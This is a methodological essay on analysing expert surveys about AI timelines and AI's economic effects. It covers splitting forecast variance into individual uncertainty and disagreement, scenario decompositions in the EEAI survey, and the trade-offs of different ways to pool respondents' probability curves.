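Economists have faced the same problem for longer, because their surveys record the probability of each bin but not how it is spread within the bin. In 2009, Joseph Engelberg, Charles Manski and Jared Williams proposed a rule for the American survey of professional forecasters. If a forecaster puts probability in three or more bins, they fit a beta distribution with a single peak. If the forecaster uses only one or two bins, they fit a distribution shaped like an isosceles triangle, because the answers contain too little information to fit a beta distribution.

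The triangular shape is also an assumption. If a respondent puts all her probability in one ten-year bin, a triangle over the whole bin has a standard deviation of 2.0 years. Spreading the probability evenly over the bin gives a standard deviation of 2.9 years and doubles the variance.

Engelberg and his co-authors therefore also calculated bounds on each forecaster's mean and median that hold however the probability is spread within each bin. The same approach works for a variance, as long as the outcome has a latest possible date. For example, the respondent with quartiles of 10 and 40 years might also give a median of 20. A quarter of her probability would then lie in each of the periods 0 to 10 years, 10 to 20, 20 to 40, and 40 to the latest date.

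Her variance is smallest when the probability in each period lies as close as possible to her mean, which puts the four quarters at 10, 20, 23.3 and 40 years. The variance is largest when they are at 0, 10, 20 and the latest possible date.

| Latest possible arrival | Smallest standard deviation | Largest standard deviation | Within share if disagreement is 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 11 years | 40 years | 23–80% |
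| 200 years | 11 years | 83 years | 23–94% |
| No limit | 11 years | No limit | 23% or more |

These bounds are too wide to be a useful estimate because they allow for distributions that nobody is likely to believe, such as one with a quarter of the probability on a single distant year. But they separate what the respondent said from what the analyst added. Her interquartile range is exactly 30 years whatever the shape of the distribution, which is a good reason to publish it beside any variance.

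### Checking the fits

The first check is to plot the worst fits with the respondents' answers marked on them. Ranking the fits by the score used to produce them may miss the worst ones, because when a respondent leaves a 10% chance and the curve leaves almost none, the squared error is at most 0.01. Adamczewski instead ranked the curves by log loss for people who gave dates and by squared error in years for people who gave probabilities, because this made his examples more intuitive. Errors in the odds are also easy to interpret. He considers a factor of 2 already substantial, so an analyst could publish the share of respondents for whom the curve is off by more than that on any answer.

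Next, the analyst should refit each respondent's answers with at least one thin-tailed and one thick-tailed family, such as the Weibull and the lognormal, and recompute individual uncertainty and disagreement for each fit. The analyst can also calculate how much of the average variance comes from the ten people with the widest curves. If they account for most of it, the result depends on how the software extended a few tails, and the analyst should check whether those people gave remote dates or whether such dates appear only in the fitted curves.

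AI Impacts plans to use Adamczewski's code for later editions of ESPAI, which would make the comparison easy to repeat.

Anyone publishing a within share should also give its range across these fits, in years and in log years. For the respondent with quartiles of 10 and 40 years, the range is 62–84% in years and 69–73% in log years. All of these figures are above 50%, so individual uncertainty is the larger part whichever of these families is used. If disagreement were 1,000 squared years instead of 400, the within share would be 39% with the Weibull and 68% with the lognormal, and researchers couldn't tell which part is larger without asking respondents about the tail.

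## Computing the split on real survey data

LEAP and the EEAI survey have both published splits of experts' forecasts into individual uncertainty and disagreement, with very different results. The two parts are about equal across LEAP's questions, but in the EEAI survey, individual uncertainty makes up more than four fifths of the variance in experts' forecasts of economic growth in 2030. Both projects use the law of total variance, so the difference must come from the questions, the respondents or how analysts handled the answers.

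### LEAP's calculation

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* illustrates the procedure with a question about the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030. Each expert gave a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile. The analysts fitted a distribution to each expert's answers, then averaged the distributions into a pooled one with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. Its variance is 22², or 484 squared points. The variances of the individual distributions average 53% of that, about 257, and the variance of their means is the other 47%, about 227.

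The experts also forecast this quantity for 2025, with a within share of 65%. This share was higher than for 2030, even though individual experts were more certain about 2025. The total standard deviation for 2025 was only 5.7 points, so individual uncertainty was about 21 squared points and disagreement about 11. For 2030, individual uncertainty was twelve times as large and disagreement twenty times as large. The within share fell only because disagreement grew faster, so a published share should be reported with the total variance.

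The split differed on other questions. For the share of new drug sales that will come from AI-discovered drugs, individual uncertainty was 41% of the variance in 2027 and 2030 and 48% in 2040. For the share of ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars, it was 53% in both 2027 and 2030. Across all percentile questions in the first three waves, individual uncertainty was 49% of the variance for experts and 37% for the public.

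The overall figures depend on which questions the survey included. Some outcomes are percentages and others are dollars, so their variances have different units and can't be added. An overall share therefore has to be some kind of average across questions, and the mix of questions changes in later waves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a fourth wave that covered topics such as technology companies' valuations and hiring. Valuations have no upper limit, which makes their splits more sensitive to the fitted tail.

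### A check that needs no fitted curves

Because the fitted tails are an assumption, the LEAP paper also reports two ranges taken straight from the answers. One is the middle half of the experts' central forecasts. The other runs from the median 25th percentile to the median 75th percentile, which roughly describes a typical expert's own range. Squaring the two widths gives a rough within share:

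rough within share = (typical own range)² ÷ [(typical own range)² + (range of central forecasts)²]

For work hours in 2030 the widths are 19 and 21 points, so the rough share is 361 ÷ (361 + 441), or 45%.

| Question and group | Middle half of central forecasts | Typical own quartiles | Rough within share | Published within share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted work hours, 2030, experts | 9–30% | 9–28% | 45% | 53% |
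| Self-driving trips, 2030, experts | 10–40% | 8–35% | 45% | 53% |
| Self-driving trips, 2030, superforecasters | 3–25% | 4–20% | 35% | 52% |
| Self-driving trips, 2030, public | 5–29% | 5–20% | 28% | 34% |
| AI-discovered drug sales, 2040, experts | 10–50% | 10–43% | 40% | 48% |

The rough shares are all 6 to 17 points lower than the published ones. This is partly because the published figures average squared spreads, so a minority of very wide forecasts raises them, while the rough figures describe a typical forecaster. The gap is largest for superforecasters, which suggests that a few of them gave unusually wide or lopsided ranges. But both methods show that members of the public disagree with each other more, relative to their own uncertainty, than the experts do.

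### Probabilities and arrival dates

These splits all concern quantities at set dates, so they don't show how much of the spread in an arrival date comes from individual uncertainty.

One LEAP question asked how likely AI is to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. These are seven famous mathematical problems, only one of which had been solved when LEAP asked. The LEAP paper's 49% figure excludes this question because respondents gave a single probability for each date, but the split for yes-or-no events still applies. For 2040, the experts' 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles were 15%, 30%, 60%, 81% and 95%. Joining these with straight lines gives an average probability of 56%, a total variance of 0.246 and a variance between experts of 0.084. Individual uncertainty is therefore about 66% of the total, even though a quarter of the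 experts put the chance at 30% or less and another quarter at 81% or more.

LEAP already has the data to split uncertainty about arrival dates into individual uncertainty and disagreement between experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's results on AGI, the typical expert's upper and lower quartiles were 26 years apart, assuming arrival before 2100. By the rough method, individual uncertainty is the larger part of the uncertainty in that conditional forecast unless the middle half of the experts' central dates spans more than 26 years.

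### The EEAI survey's extra step

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, report the results of the EEAI survey. Their final sample includes 69 economists and 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, whom they call AI experts. They added scenarios to the split to find out whether experts disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve or about what it will do to the economy.

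Respondents gave 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for outcomes such as US GDP growth, first overall and then assuming rapid AI progress by 2030. They also gave the probability of that rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. They gave only central forecasts for the slow and moderate scenarios, so Karger and colleagues merged those two and inferred each person's forecast for the combined scenario from their other answers.

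Let p be someone's probability of rapid progress, and let m and v be a mean and a variance, with U for the overall forecast, R for the rapid scenario and S for the merged slow and moderate one. The overall forecast is a mixture of the other two, so

m_S = (m_U − p × m_R) ÷ (1 − p)

v_S = [v_U + m_U² − p(v_R + m_R²)] ÷ (1 − p) − m_S²

Suppose someone gave the economists' median answer to every question about growth in 2030. She forecasts growth of 2.5% overall, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. She thinks rapid progress is 10% likely, and if it happens, she expects growth of 3.3%, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points. The formulas then imply a forecast of 2.4% under slow or moderate progress, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points.

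The paper's appendix demonstrates the split on two invented forecasters. Call them Ines and Jonas.

| | Growth if progress is rapid | Growth if slow or moderate | Chance of rapid progress | Overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 8.0%, standard deviation 0.9 | 2.0%, standard deviation 0.6 | 40% | 4.40% |
| Jonas | 6.0%, standard deviation 0.9 | 2.4%, standard deviation 0.6 | 10% | 2.76% |

The calculation begins with a pooled mean for each scenario. Ines gives rapid progress four times the probability that Jonas does, so her forecast gets four times the weight in that scenario, and the pooled mean is 7.6%. For slow or moderate progress, the pooled mean is 2.24%. The two means differ by 5.36 points, which is 28.7 when squared.

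| Part | Where it comes from | Squared points | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within scenario, within forecaster | Each person's uncertainty once the scenario is known | 0.47 | 8% |
| Within scenario, between forecasters | Different forecasts for the same scenario | 0.19 | 3% |
| Between scenarios, within forecaster | Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 4.74 | 78% |
| Between scenarios, between forecasters | Different probabilities of rapid progress | 0.65 | 11% |
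| Total | | 6.05 | 100% |

The 4.74 is 28.7 times the average of p(1 − p), which is 0.165. The 0.65 is 28.7 times the variance of the two probabilities, 0.0225.

### Why the parts do not add up to a within share

Ines and Jonas have overall means of 4.40% and 2.76%, which have a variance of 0.67. In the plain two-way split, the kind LEAP publishes, this is the disagreement, and it makes up 11% of the total variance. The two between-forecaster parts sum to 0.84, or 14% of the variance, so adding them overstates disagreement as the two-way split defines it.

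The difference arises because some of their disagreements cancel out. Ines expects more growth than Jonas if progress is rapid and less if it is not, so these differences have little effect on her overall mean, but the four-part split counts them in full.

Disagreements can also reinforce each other, which makes the error larger and reverses its direction. Suppose Ines's forecast for slow or moderate progress were 4% and Jonas's were 2%, with everything else unchanged. Ines would then expect more growth than Jonas in both scenarios and also think the faster one more likely than he does. Disagreement would be 45% under the plain split, but the two between-forecaster parts would sum to only 25%.

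An analyst who has only the published parts can calculate an upper limit on disagreement in the plain split by adding the square roots of the two between-forecaster shares and squaring the sum. For AI experts' forecasts of growth in 2030, those shares are 14.3% and 0.5%, so disagreement is at most 20% and the within share is at least 80%. So the trap can't explain why LEAP's within share is so much lower. It would matter more in a survey whose respondents expected very different outcomes under each scenario.

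### What the four parts show

The table gives the AI experts' results for three outcomes. Labor force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. Wealth inequality is the share of wealth that the richest 10% of households own.

| Outcome | Within scenario, within forecaster | Within scenario, between forecasters | Between scenarios, within forecaster | Between scenarios, between forecasters |
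|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2030 | 79.7% | 14.3% | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| GDP growth, 2050 | 65.1% | 31.1% | 3.3% | 0.4% |
| Labor force participation, 2030 | 83.0% | 15.5% | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Labor force participation, 2050 | 34.0% | 61.7% | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| Wealth inequality, 2030 | 79.0% | 16.1% | 4.3% | 0.5% |
| Wealth inequality, 2050 | 79.6% | 18.1% | 2.0% | 0.3% |

Participation in 2050 is the only outcome here for which disagreement is the larger part. The total standard deviation rises from 3.9 points in 2030 to 6.9 in 2050. In squared points, disagreement within scenarios grows about twelvefold, while individual uncertainty within scenarios grows by only about a quarter. AI experts are therefore not much less sure of their own forecasts for 2050 than for 2030, but their forecasts are much further apart.

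Economists' results for growth in 2030 are similar to the AI experts', at 78.7%, 16.1%, 4.9% and 0.3%. Karger and colleagues conclude from such figures that experts disagree mainly about AI's economic effects. Tom Cunningham had argued in 2025 that forecasters instead agree on the economics but disagree about how capable AI will become.

The conclusion depends partly on how the scenarios are grouped. The analysts merged the slow and moderate scenarios, so disagreement about which of the two will occur counts as disagreement within a scenario. Only disagreement about rapid progress counts as disagreement between scenarios, and economists differed much less on that than on slow progress. The middle half of their probabilities ran from 6.7% to 20% for rapid progress and from 16.8% to 60% for slow progress.

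This matters little for growth. The economists' probabilities of slow progress have a standard deviation of roughly 32 points, and their median growth forecasts for the slow and moderate scenarios are 2.0% and 2.6%. Multiplying the 0.6-point gap by 32% gives 0.19 points, the square of which is about 2% of the total variance. Reassigning that 2% to disagreement about AI progress would make that disagreement several times larger than the published 0.3%, but still far below the roughly 14% that would remain.

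Respondents may also have interpreted the same scenario differently, which is harder to measure. Each scenario combines office work, science and robotics, and Karger and colleagues concede that two respondents could assume different capabilities within it. The difference between their forecasts would then look like a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues judge from the written explanations that this happened too rarely to change the result.

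The paper's abstract also attributes the disagreement to the effects of "highly capable AI systems", which fits some outcomes better than others. For participation in 2050, the slow and moderate scenarios account for 51.6 of the AI experts' 61.7 points, and the rapid scenario for only 10.2, partly because experts think it unlikely. For economists' forecasts of growth in 2030, the rapid scenario has only about 14% of the probability but accounts for about a third of the disagreement within scenarios, so economists disagree more about growth if AI progress is rapid.

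### Dropped forecasts

The formula for v_S can produce a negative variance, which is impossible. If the earlier respondent with the median economist's answers gave rapid progress a 40% chance instead of 10%, her implied variance for slow or moderate progress would be −0.3. Her overall range would be too narrow for a rapid scenario that likely and that uncertain. Karger and colleagues excluded such forecasts from the split.

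| Group | Forecasts dropped, depending on outcome and year |
|---|---|
| Economists | 6–16% |
| AI experts | 10–30% |
| Superforecasters | 0–17% |
| Public | 22–42% |

(The body of the paper gives 11–21% for economists, which does not match the appendix table.)

This rule can remove people who are consistent and very uncertain, so it may not raise the within share even though it also removes people whose overall ranges are narrow. Suppose an economist gives rapid progress an 8% chance and expects growth of around 8% if it happens and around 2% otherwise, with a standard deviation of one percentage point in each case. Her 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles are 0.8%, 2.1% and 4.0%. A normal curve fitted to them by least squares has a variance of about 1.6, but her scenario answers imply a variance of at least 2.9. The analysts would drop her because the curve doesn't capture her small chance of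 rapid growth, although her true variance, 3.6, is about twice the average among the experts they kept. Karger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a poor fit, as well as inconsistent beliefs, can cause these failures.

The exclusions could therefore have raised or lowered the within-forecaster share, but a worst-case calculation limits how much they could have raised it. For growth in 2030, the analysts dropped 22% of AI experts' forecasts, and the two within-forecaster parts sum to 85% for the rest. If the dropped forecasters had been completely certain, and their central forecasts were spread like those of the remaining forecasters, including them would lower the share only to about 82%. For the share to fall to LEAP's 49%, disagreement in the full group would also have to be nearly five times as large as among the remaining forecasters.

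The effect may be greater for the public. In LEAP, the within-forecaster share was 12 points lower for the public than for experts. In the EEAI survey, however, the public's two within-forecaster parts for growth in 2030 sum to 82%, close to the experts' figure. Careless answers add to measured disagreement, and the EEAI analysts asked people with inconsistent answers to revise them, then dropped 38% of the public's growth forecasts for 2030.

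### Why LEAP finds more disagreement

LEAP repeated part of the EEAI survey in February 2026, so we can test whether LEAP's panel simply disagrees more. The panelists gave forecasts at the same three percentiles for growth, participation and wealth inequality. The table uses the rough method for all experts in each survey, except that each typical own range is first divided by 1.9, because the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile of a normal curve is 1.9 times the interquartile range.

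| Outcome | EEAI, rough within share | LEAP in February 2026, rough within share | EEAI, published within-forecaster parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2030 | 73% | 87% | 84% |
| Labor force participation, 2030 | 72% | 71% | 86% |
| Wealth inequality, 2030 | 75% | 74% | 84% |
| GDP growth, 2050 | 46% | 54% | 73% |
| Labor force participation, 2050 | 55% | 36% | 48% |
| Wealth inequality, 2050 | 66% | 45% | 81% |

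For 2030, LEAP's experts disagreed no more than the EEAI experts did. LEAP's rough within shares are between 71% and 87%, compared with 45% for its earlier forecasts of work hours and self-driving trips in the same year. So most of the gap must come from something about the earlier questions rather than the people answering them. The mix of experts doesn't seem to be hiding greater disagreement among LEAP's experts either. Economists made up 57% of the EEAI experts and 23% of LEAP's, but LEAP also has the higher rough within share for growth in 2030 among economists alone and among AI experts alone. For 2050 the comparison is less clear, because LEAP's experts disagreed more on two of the three outcomes.

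The gap is just as large when both surveys ask about 2030, so the difference in dates can't explain it. Dates could have mattered because longer horizons usually lower the within share, and the EEAI survey's other year, 2050, is later than any in LEAP's first waves.

The choice of percentiles probably explains only a little of the difference. On a lopsided forecast with a long tail, the 10th and 90th percentiles imply a larger spread than the quartiles do. If everyone's forecast were lognormal, with quartiles at half and twice the median, switching from quartiles to the outer percentiles would raise a rough share of 45% to about 54%, well short of 71%. The experiments described earlier also suggest that people make wide intervals too narrow by more than they do quartiles, which would lower the share.

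The fitted shape is also an unlikely cause. Karger and colleagues fit a normal curve only to growth. For participation and wealth inequality they use a beta distribution, as LEAP does for percentages, and the published within-forecaster parts for 2030 are just as high as for growth. The rough shares, which don't require fitting individual curves, show the same contrast. They also include the forecasts that failed the variance test, so excluding those forecasts can't be the main reason for the contrast.

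These choices may still affect particular results. For growth in 2050, the EEAI survey's rough share is 46%, but its published parts sum to 73%. Exclusions and fitted curves could contribute to that difference, as could Karger and colleagues' decision to treat growth above 10% as 10%.

The difference most likely comes from the outcomes being forecast. US growth and labor force participation have decades of records, which the survey displayed prominently beside the questions. Experts who start from the same chart will give similar central forecasts, and seeing its ups and downs will lead them to give wide ranges. Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have relied too heavily on this history. AI-assisted work hours had almost no history when LEAP asked about them, so each expert had to decide how fast a small number would grow. Small differences in assumed growth rates lead to very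 different levels by 2030. If this explanation is right, forecasts of when AI will reach a milestone should resemble the forecasts from LEAP's earlier questions more than the economic ones, because there is no record of past arrivals to start from.

The February wave doesn't prove this, because LEAP changed the outcomes and the percentiles together. Several comparisons could separate the remaining causes.

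| Possible cause | Comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| Respondents | Plain two-way splits of the February LEAP data and the EEAI data, with economists and AI experts analyzed separately |
| Outcome | AI-assisted work hours and GDP growth in the same year, from the same people, with the same percentiles |
| Historical data | The same growth question with the chart shown to a random half of respondents |
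| Percentiles | Quartiles for a random half of respondents and the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for the rest |
| Fitted shape | Both datasets refitted with the same set of curves |
| Exclusions | The EEAI split with and without the dropped forecasts, in its plain two-way form |

The plain split doesn't need v_S, so it can include everyone with usable overall percentiles, even if their scenario answers conflict with those percentiles. For the outcome, the EEAI survey already comes close to the required comparison because it asked the same respondents about both growth and AI-assisted work hours. The median economist forecast that 10.1% of work hours would be AI-assisted in 2030, but the published split covers only five economic outcomes, not work hours. A future edition could also ask for the 10th and 90th percentiles of work hours, which would add two answers per respondent for each year.

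## Pooling the answers and reporting the spread

ESPAI and LEAP both pool forecasts by averaging respondents' probabilities. The law of total variance applies only to this kind of pooled curve. Other ways of combining the same answers can leave out much of the disagreement, so a published curve may look narrow because of the analyst's method, even if the experts disagree widely.

### Combining two curves

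An analyst can combine curves vertically, using each person's probability for a given year, or horizontally, using the year in which each person reaches a given probability. Suppose 60 of 100 respondents are sure that a milestone will arrive between 2030 and 2050 and think every year in that period equally likely. The other 40 believe the same about 2060 to 2080.

| Method | Pooled curve | Interquartile range | Standard deviation |
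|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | Rises to 60% by 2050, stays flat until 2060, reaches 100% in 2080 | 29 years | 16 years |
| Median | Rises from 0% in 2030 to 100% in 2050 | 10 years | 6 years |
| Mean of years | Rises from 0% in 2042 to 100% in 2062 | 10 years | 6 years |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0% until 2050, undefined until 2060, then 100% | None | None |

Averaging the probabilities gives a variance of 249 squared years, of which 216 come from disagreement. The median omits all of the disagreement because 60 of the 100 people give the same probability in every year, so the middle answer is always theirs. If 11 of the 60 switched to the other group's answers, the median curve would shift later by 30 years, while the mean curve would move by at most 11 percentage points in any year.

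Even when respondents hold many different curves, as real ones do, the median curve is a reasonable picture of one typical respondent's uncertainty but leaves out much of the group's disagreement. If the curves all had the same shape and differed only in their dates, the median curve would be the middle respondent's own. If their widths differ too, the median curve's quartiles are the medians of the respondents' quartiles. The range between those two medians is the "typical own range" used earlier to check LEAP's split without fitted curves.

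Taking the median probability for each year gives the same curve as taking the median year for each probability. With an odd number of respondents, the median probability for 2050 is at least 30% exactly when more than half of them give a probability of at least 30% by 2050. The median date for reaching 30% is 2050 or earlier under exactly the same condition.

When forecasts are pooled by taking means, averaging the years respondents give for each probability produces a different distribution from averaging the probabilities they give for each year. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* shows that the two distributions have the same mean, but averaging years always gives a lower variance. In the example, averaging years also puts half the probability in the 2050s, when no respondent expects the milestone. *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence* (Cooke,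 2022) examines this kind of average in 49 studies of expert judgment. In 28 of them, a test at the 5% level would reject the hypothesis that the averaged forecasts were statistically accurate.

Averaging years is also a problem for AI timelines because dates have no upper limit. *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom's survey, reports a mean of 2183 and a median of 2075 for the year by which high-level machine intelligence has a 90% chance of existing. In ESPAI, some people answered "never", which would push the average year almost infinitely far into the future.

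### Odds and extreme answers

The geometric mean of odds multiplies everyone's odds and takes the nth root:

pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

If one expert says 1% and another says 10%, their odds are 1 to 99 and 1 to 9. The geometric mean of those odds is about 1 to 30, or 3.2%, while the ordinary average of the two percentages is 5.5%. If the first expert says 0.1% instead, the pooled figure falls to 1.0%, but the ordinary average only to 5.05%. People who favor pooling the odds point out that 0.1% is a much stronger claim than 1%, and the ordinary average barely reflects the difference.

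*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the ordinary average when someone trusts both experts but does not know which one to believe. If one expert says 1%, the other says 10%, and each is equally likely to be right, the chance of the event is 5.5%. The geometric mean of odds is more attractive if the experts have separate evidence and an expert who says 0.1% has reason to be that sure.

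In a large survey, a few people without such reasons can determine the result. A single answer of 0% or 100% determines the pooled odds, and if both appear, the odds are undefined (see the section on rounding). Removing the people who typed those numbers would not solve the problem, because AI Impacts found that many of the curves fitted to the 2023 ESPAI data were indistinguishable from 0% or 100% in nearly every year.

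A cap replaces extreme probabilities with less extreme ones, which makes the calculation possible. In the example with 100 respondents, 60 give a 100% probability of arrival by 2055 and 40 give 0%.

| Lowest and highest probability allowed | Pooled probability for 2055 |
|---|---|
| 10% and 90% | 61% |
| 1% and 99% | 71% |
| 0.1% and 99.9% | 80% |
| 0.01% and 99.99% | 86% |
| Ordinary average, no cap | 60% |

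Each row reflects a different assumption about what respondents meant by the same answers. A cap of 1% treats everyone who said 0% as having meant 1%, and everyone who said 100% as having meant 99%. The survey does not show which cap is right. Adamczewski found that for both HLMI and FAOL the ordinary average is roughly equivalent to using the odds with a cap of about 10%. He considers that cap extreme, since half the respondents had been asked specifically for their 10% and 90% dates.

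### The effect on the 2023 ESPAI results

Adamczewski compared the mean and the median for HLMI, FAOL and four occupations. In every case, the median gave lower probabilities for early years, higher ones for later years, and a narrower curve. For early years, most people give a low probability and a few give a high one, which raises the mean. For later years, most people are nearly certain and a few doubters lower the mean.

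The mean curve for FAOL does not reach 80% until 2843 because of the doubters. If 19% of respondents put the probability near zero, the other 81% must be about 99% sure before the mean reaches 80%. Most of the fitted curves are close to 100% by 2500, but the rest keep the mean below 80%. Nobody gave a forecast for 2843, and the date depends heavily on how the gamma curves extend the doubters' answers.

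Adamczewski's headline curve uses the median and also merges the answers on HLMI and FAOL. It uses flexible distributions instead of gamma curves, but that change hardly affects the pooled result. The third row of this table shows the estimated effect of merging alone. The estimate is the average of the two published mean curves, with straight lines joining their known points.

| Curve | 20% likely | 50% likely | 80% likely |
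|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, mean (estimate) | About 2037 | About 2080 | Between 2110 and 2843 |
| Both questions, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The 2110 in the second row comes from the reanalysis. The original paper gives 2116.)

Merging the HLMI and FAOL forecasts explains most of the change in the 50% date from 2047 to 2073. With the mean, merging alone would move it to about 2080, or a little earlier because the real curves flatten as they rise. Using the median instead of the mean explains the narrower spread. It moves the 20% date about a decade later and the 80% date at least seven years earlier, possibly centuries earlier. The final 80% date, 2103, is earlier than the one for HLMI alone, although half the weight comes from the much later FAOL forecasts.

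Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement. He chose it because it gives the same answer in both directions, and he considers the mean a reasonable alternative. The mean is better for someone who wants the pooled curve to include disagreement. Reporting the median as well is useful, since a large gap between the two shows that opinion is lopsided or split. The trimmed pool described in *Forecast combinations* (2022) is a compromise that drops some forecasts and averages the rest.

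### Whether to merge HLMI and FAOL

The main argument for merging the two questions is that their definitions describe nearly the same event, so they can be treated as two wordings of one question. Readers also tend to remember a single date, and publishing two lets them choose which. Adamczewski checked 20 articles citing the 2023 results, and seven reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, which was the earlier forecast, and the seventh gave both.

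He adds that the original analysis already merges the two answer formats, although they also give different results. To be consistent, someone who objects to merging different wordings should also object to merging the formats.

The case against merging is that nobody knows why the two forecasts differ. If respondents had different events in mind, the merged curve describes neither event. Even if they had the same event in mind, an official who sees only the merged 50% date of 2073 can't tell that changing the wording moves the forecast by about 69 years.

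Merging the two questions also adds to the measured disagreement. If they have equal weight and their mean dates are 69 years apart, the formula used earlier for answer formats gives an added variance of 69²/4, or about 1,190 squared years. The 69 years is the gap between the 50% dates, used here as a stand-in for the gap between the means. An analyst who merges the questions should report this added variance as the effect of wording, separately from differences among people who answered the same question.

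The merged forecast also depends on how the questions are weighted. More than twice as many people answered the HLMI question as the FAOL one, so Adamczewski resampled the FAOL answers to give the two questions equal weight. The merged mean for 2110 is 65% when each question has equal weight, and about 71% when each answer does. Resampled copies contain no new information, so they should not count as extra respondents in a confidence band.

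The safest headline gives both dates. If a reader needs one number, a merged date can appear beside them, along with the weights used and the gap between the two dates.

### Does averaging make forecasts too vague?

Statisticians have a different objection to averaging probabilities. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) showed in *Combining probability forecasts* that any weighted average of distinct, calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated and not sharp enough. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, events she gives an 80% chance happen 80% of the time.

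For example, suppose a milestone has a 50% chance of arriving by 2035, before two experts each see separate evidence about it. Each expert's evidence points the right way 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. An expert whose evidence points toward arrival forecasts 80% and is calibrated. When both experts forecast 80%, their average is also 80%, but the milestone arrives 94% of the time because both pieces of evidence are rarely wrong together.

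Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, extended the result to whole distributions, such as those for arrival dates. Once an outcome is known, it has a percentile on each expert's curve. Over many forecasts, a calibrated expert's percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The outcome's percentile on the pooled curve is the average of its percentiles on the experts' curves. Unless the experts' percentiles always move together, this average varies less than they do, so outcomes fall near the middle of the pooled curve too often. If two calibrated experts' percentiles were unrelated, only 4% of outcomes would fall outside the pooled 80% interval, instead of 20%.

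In *Forecast Uncertainty, Disagreement, and the Linear Pool*, Knüppel and Krüger (2021) calculated the size of the effect. Suppose forecasters' own variances match their squared errors on average. Let V be the average individual variance and D the expected disagreement. The average forecast then has an expected squared error of V − D, by the same algebra that Lahiri and Sheng used. The pooled distribution's variance is V + D, which is too large by 2D. If V is 80 and D is 20, the pooled variance is 100 when it should be 60, and the standard deviation is 29% too large.

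Knüppel and Krüger propose shifting every forecaster's distribution to the common mean before averaging. This reduces the pooled variance by D, but it is still too large by D. The method did better than ordinary averaging in their simulations and in forecasts of inflation. Ranjan and Gneiting propose a formula that recalibrates the average, but fitting it requires a record of past forecasts and outcomes, and no such record exists for HLMI.

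These corrections would be risky for AI timelines because they assume that individual experts are calibrated. In any group with a within share below 50%, such as experts A and B, V − D is negative, so the members can't all be as accurate as they expect. LEAP's experts have an average within share of 49%. People's stated ranges are also usually too narrow, and averaging partly corrects for that. Gneiting and Ranjan suggest this as one reason averaging works well in practice.

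A pooled curve doesn't need to be calibrated to describe a group's beliefs. It gives the probability of each arrival date for someone who picks a respondent at random and adopts her forecast. Lahiri and colleagues argue that this is the right measure of uncertainty for a policymaker using a panel of experts, and that it should include their disagreement. Analysts can publish the mean curve on this basis, as long as they caption it as a summary of respondents' beliefs and don't claim that four out of five such events will fall inside its 80% interval.

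*Forecast combinations* notes that a more diverse set of forecasts can improve the central forecast while making the pooled distribution too wide. Survey designers who recruit economists as well as computer scientists might therefore get a better 50% date but too wide a distribution around it.

### What to report

A report on a timeline survey should give at least two points on the pooled curve, the range of opinion among respondents, the typical respondent's own uncertainty, and the results for each question format. This table gives these for HLMI in the 2023 ESPAI.

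| Item | Result for HLMI | What the spread includes |
|---|---|---|
| Two points on the mean curve | 20% by 2031, 80% by 2110 | Individual uncertainty, disagreement and format |
| Range of respondents | For arrival within 20 years, the middle 70% of answers run from 4% to 75% | Disagreement among people who gave probabilities |
| Typical individual interval | 10% by 2028, 90% by 2073 | Individual uncertainty among people who gave dates |
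| Question format | 50% by 2040 from dates, by 2057 from probabilities | The effect of format |
| Question wording | 50% by 2047 for HLMI, by 2116 for FAOL | The effect of wording, or a real difference between the events |

The typical interval runs from the median 10% date to the median 90% date. For people who gave probabilities, it would end after 2063, the last year they were asked about. The table also shows that pooling widens the spread. The typical interval covers 80% of a person's probability in 45 years, while the pooled curve covers only 60% in 79 years.

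Reporting the middle half of respondents is better than reporting the middle 70%, because wider ranges soon cover most of the chart. AI Impacts gives numbers for the middle half only for the merged questions. For 2048, a quarter of respondents were below a 1% probability and a quarter were above 60%. For 2103, the middle half ran from 25% to 100%. These figures come from fitted curves, since the survey did not ask about either year.

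The caption should also state the number of answers, the pooling method and any condition in the question, such as the assumption about science in the HLMI question. If the report includes a confidence band for the mean, the caption should state that the band measures only sampling error.

### Common misreadings

The range of experts' median dates measures how much the experts disagree, but readers often mistake it for a confidence interval. If half the experts give medians between 2035 and 2060, there isn't necessarily a 50% chance of arrival in those years. If every expert gave a median of 2050 but thought the milestone could easily come decades earlier or later, the range of medians would have no width, even though everyone was very unsure.

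Readers can also easily mistake a share of respondents for a probability. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that half of a group of forecasters expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040. If "expected" means that a forecaster's median date was no later than the year given, then 90% of the group gave at least a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040, and the rest gave less. The group's average probability for 2040 could therefore be anywhere from 45% to just under 95%.

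The phrase "the median expert", which AI Impacts uses in its suggested summary of the 2048 and 2103 dates, can mislead too. Different people may be in the middle at each date, so there may be no expert with that curve. Readers may also mistake the 55 years between those dates for the full spread of expert opinion, although the median leaves out much of the disagreement.

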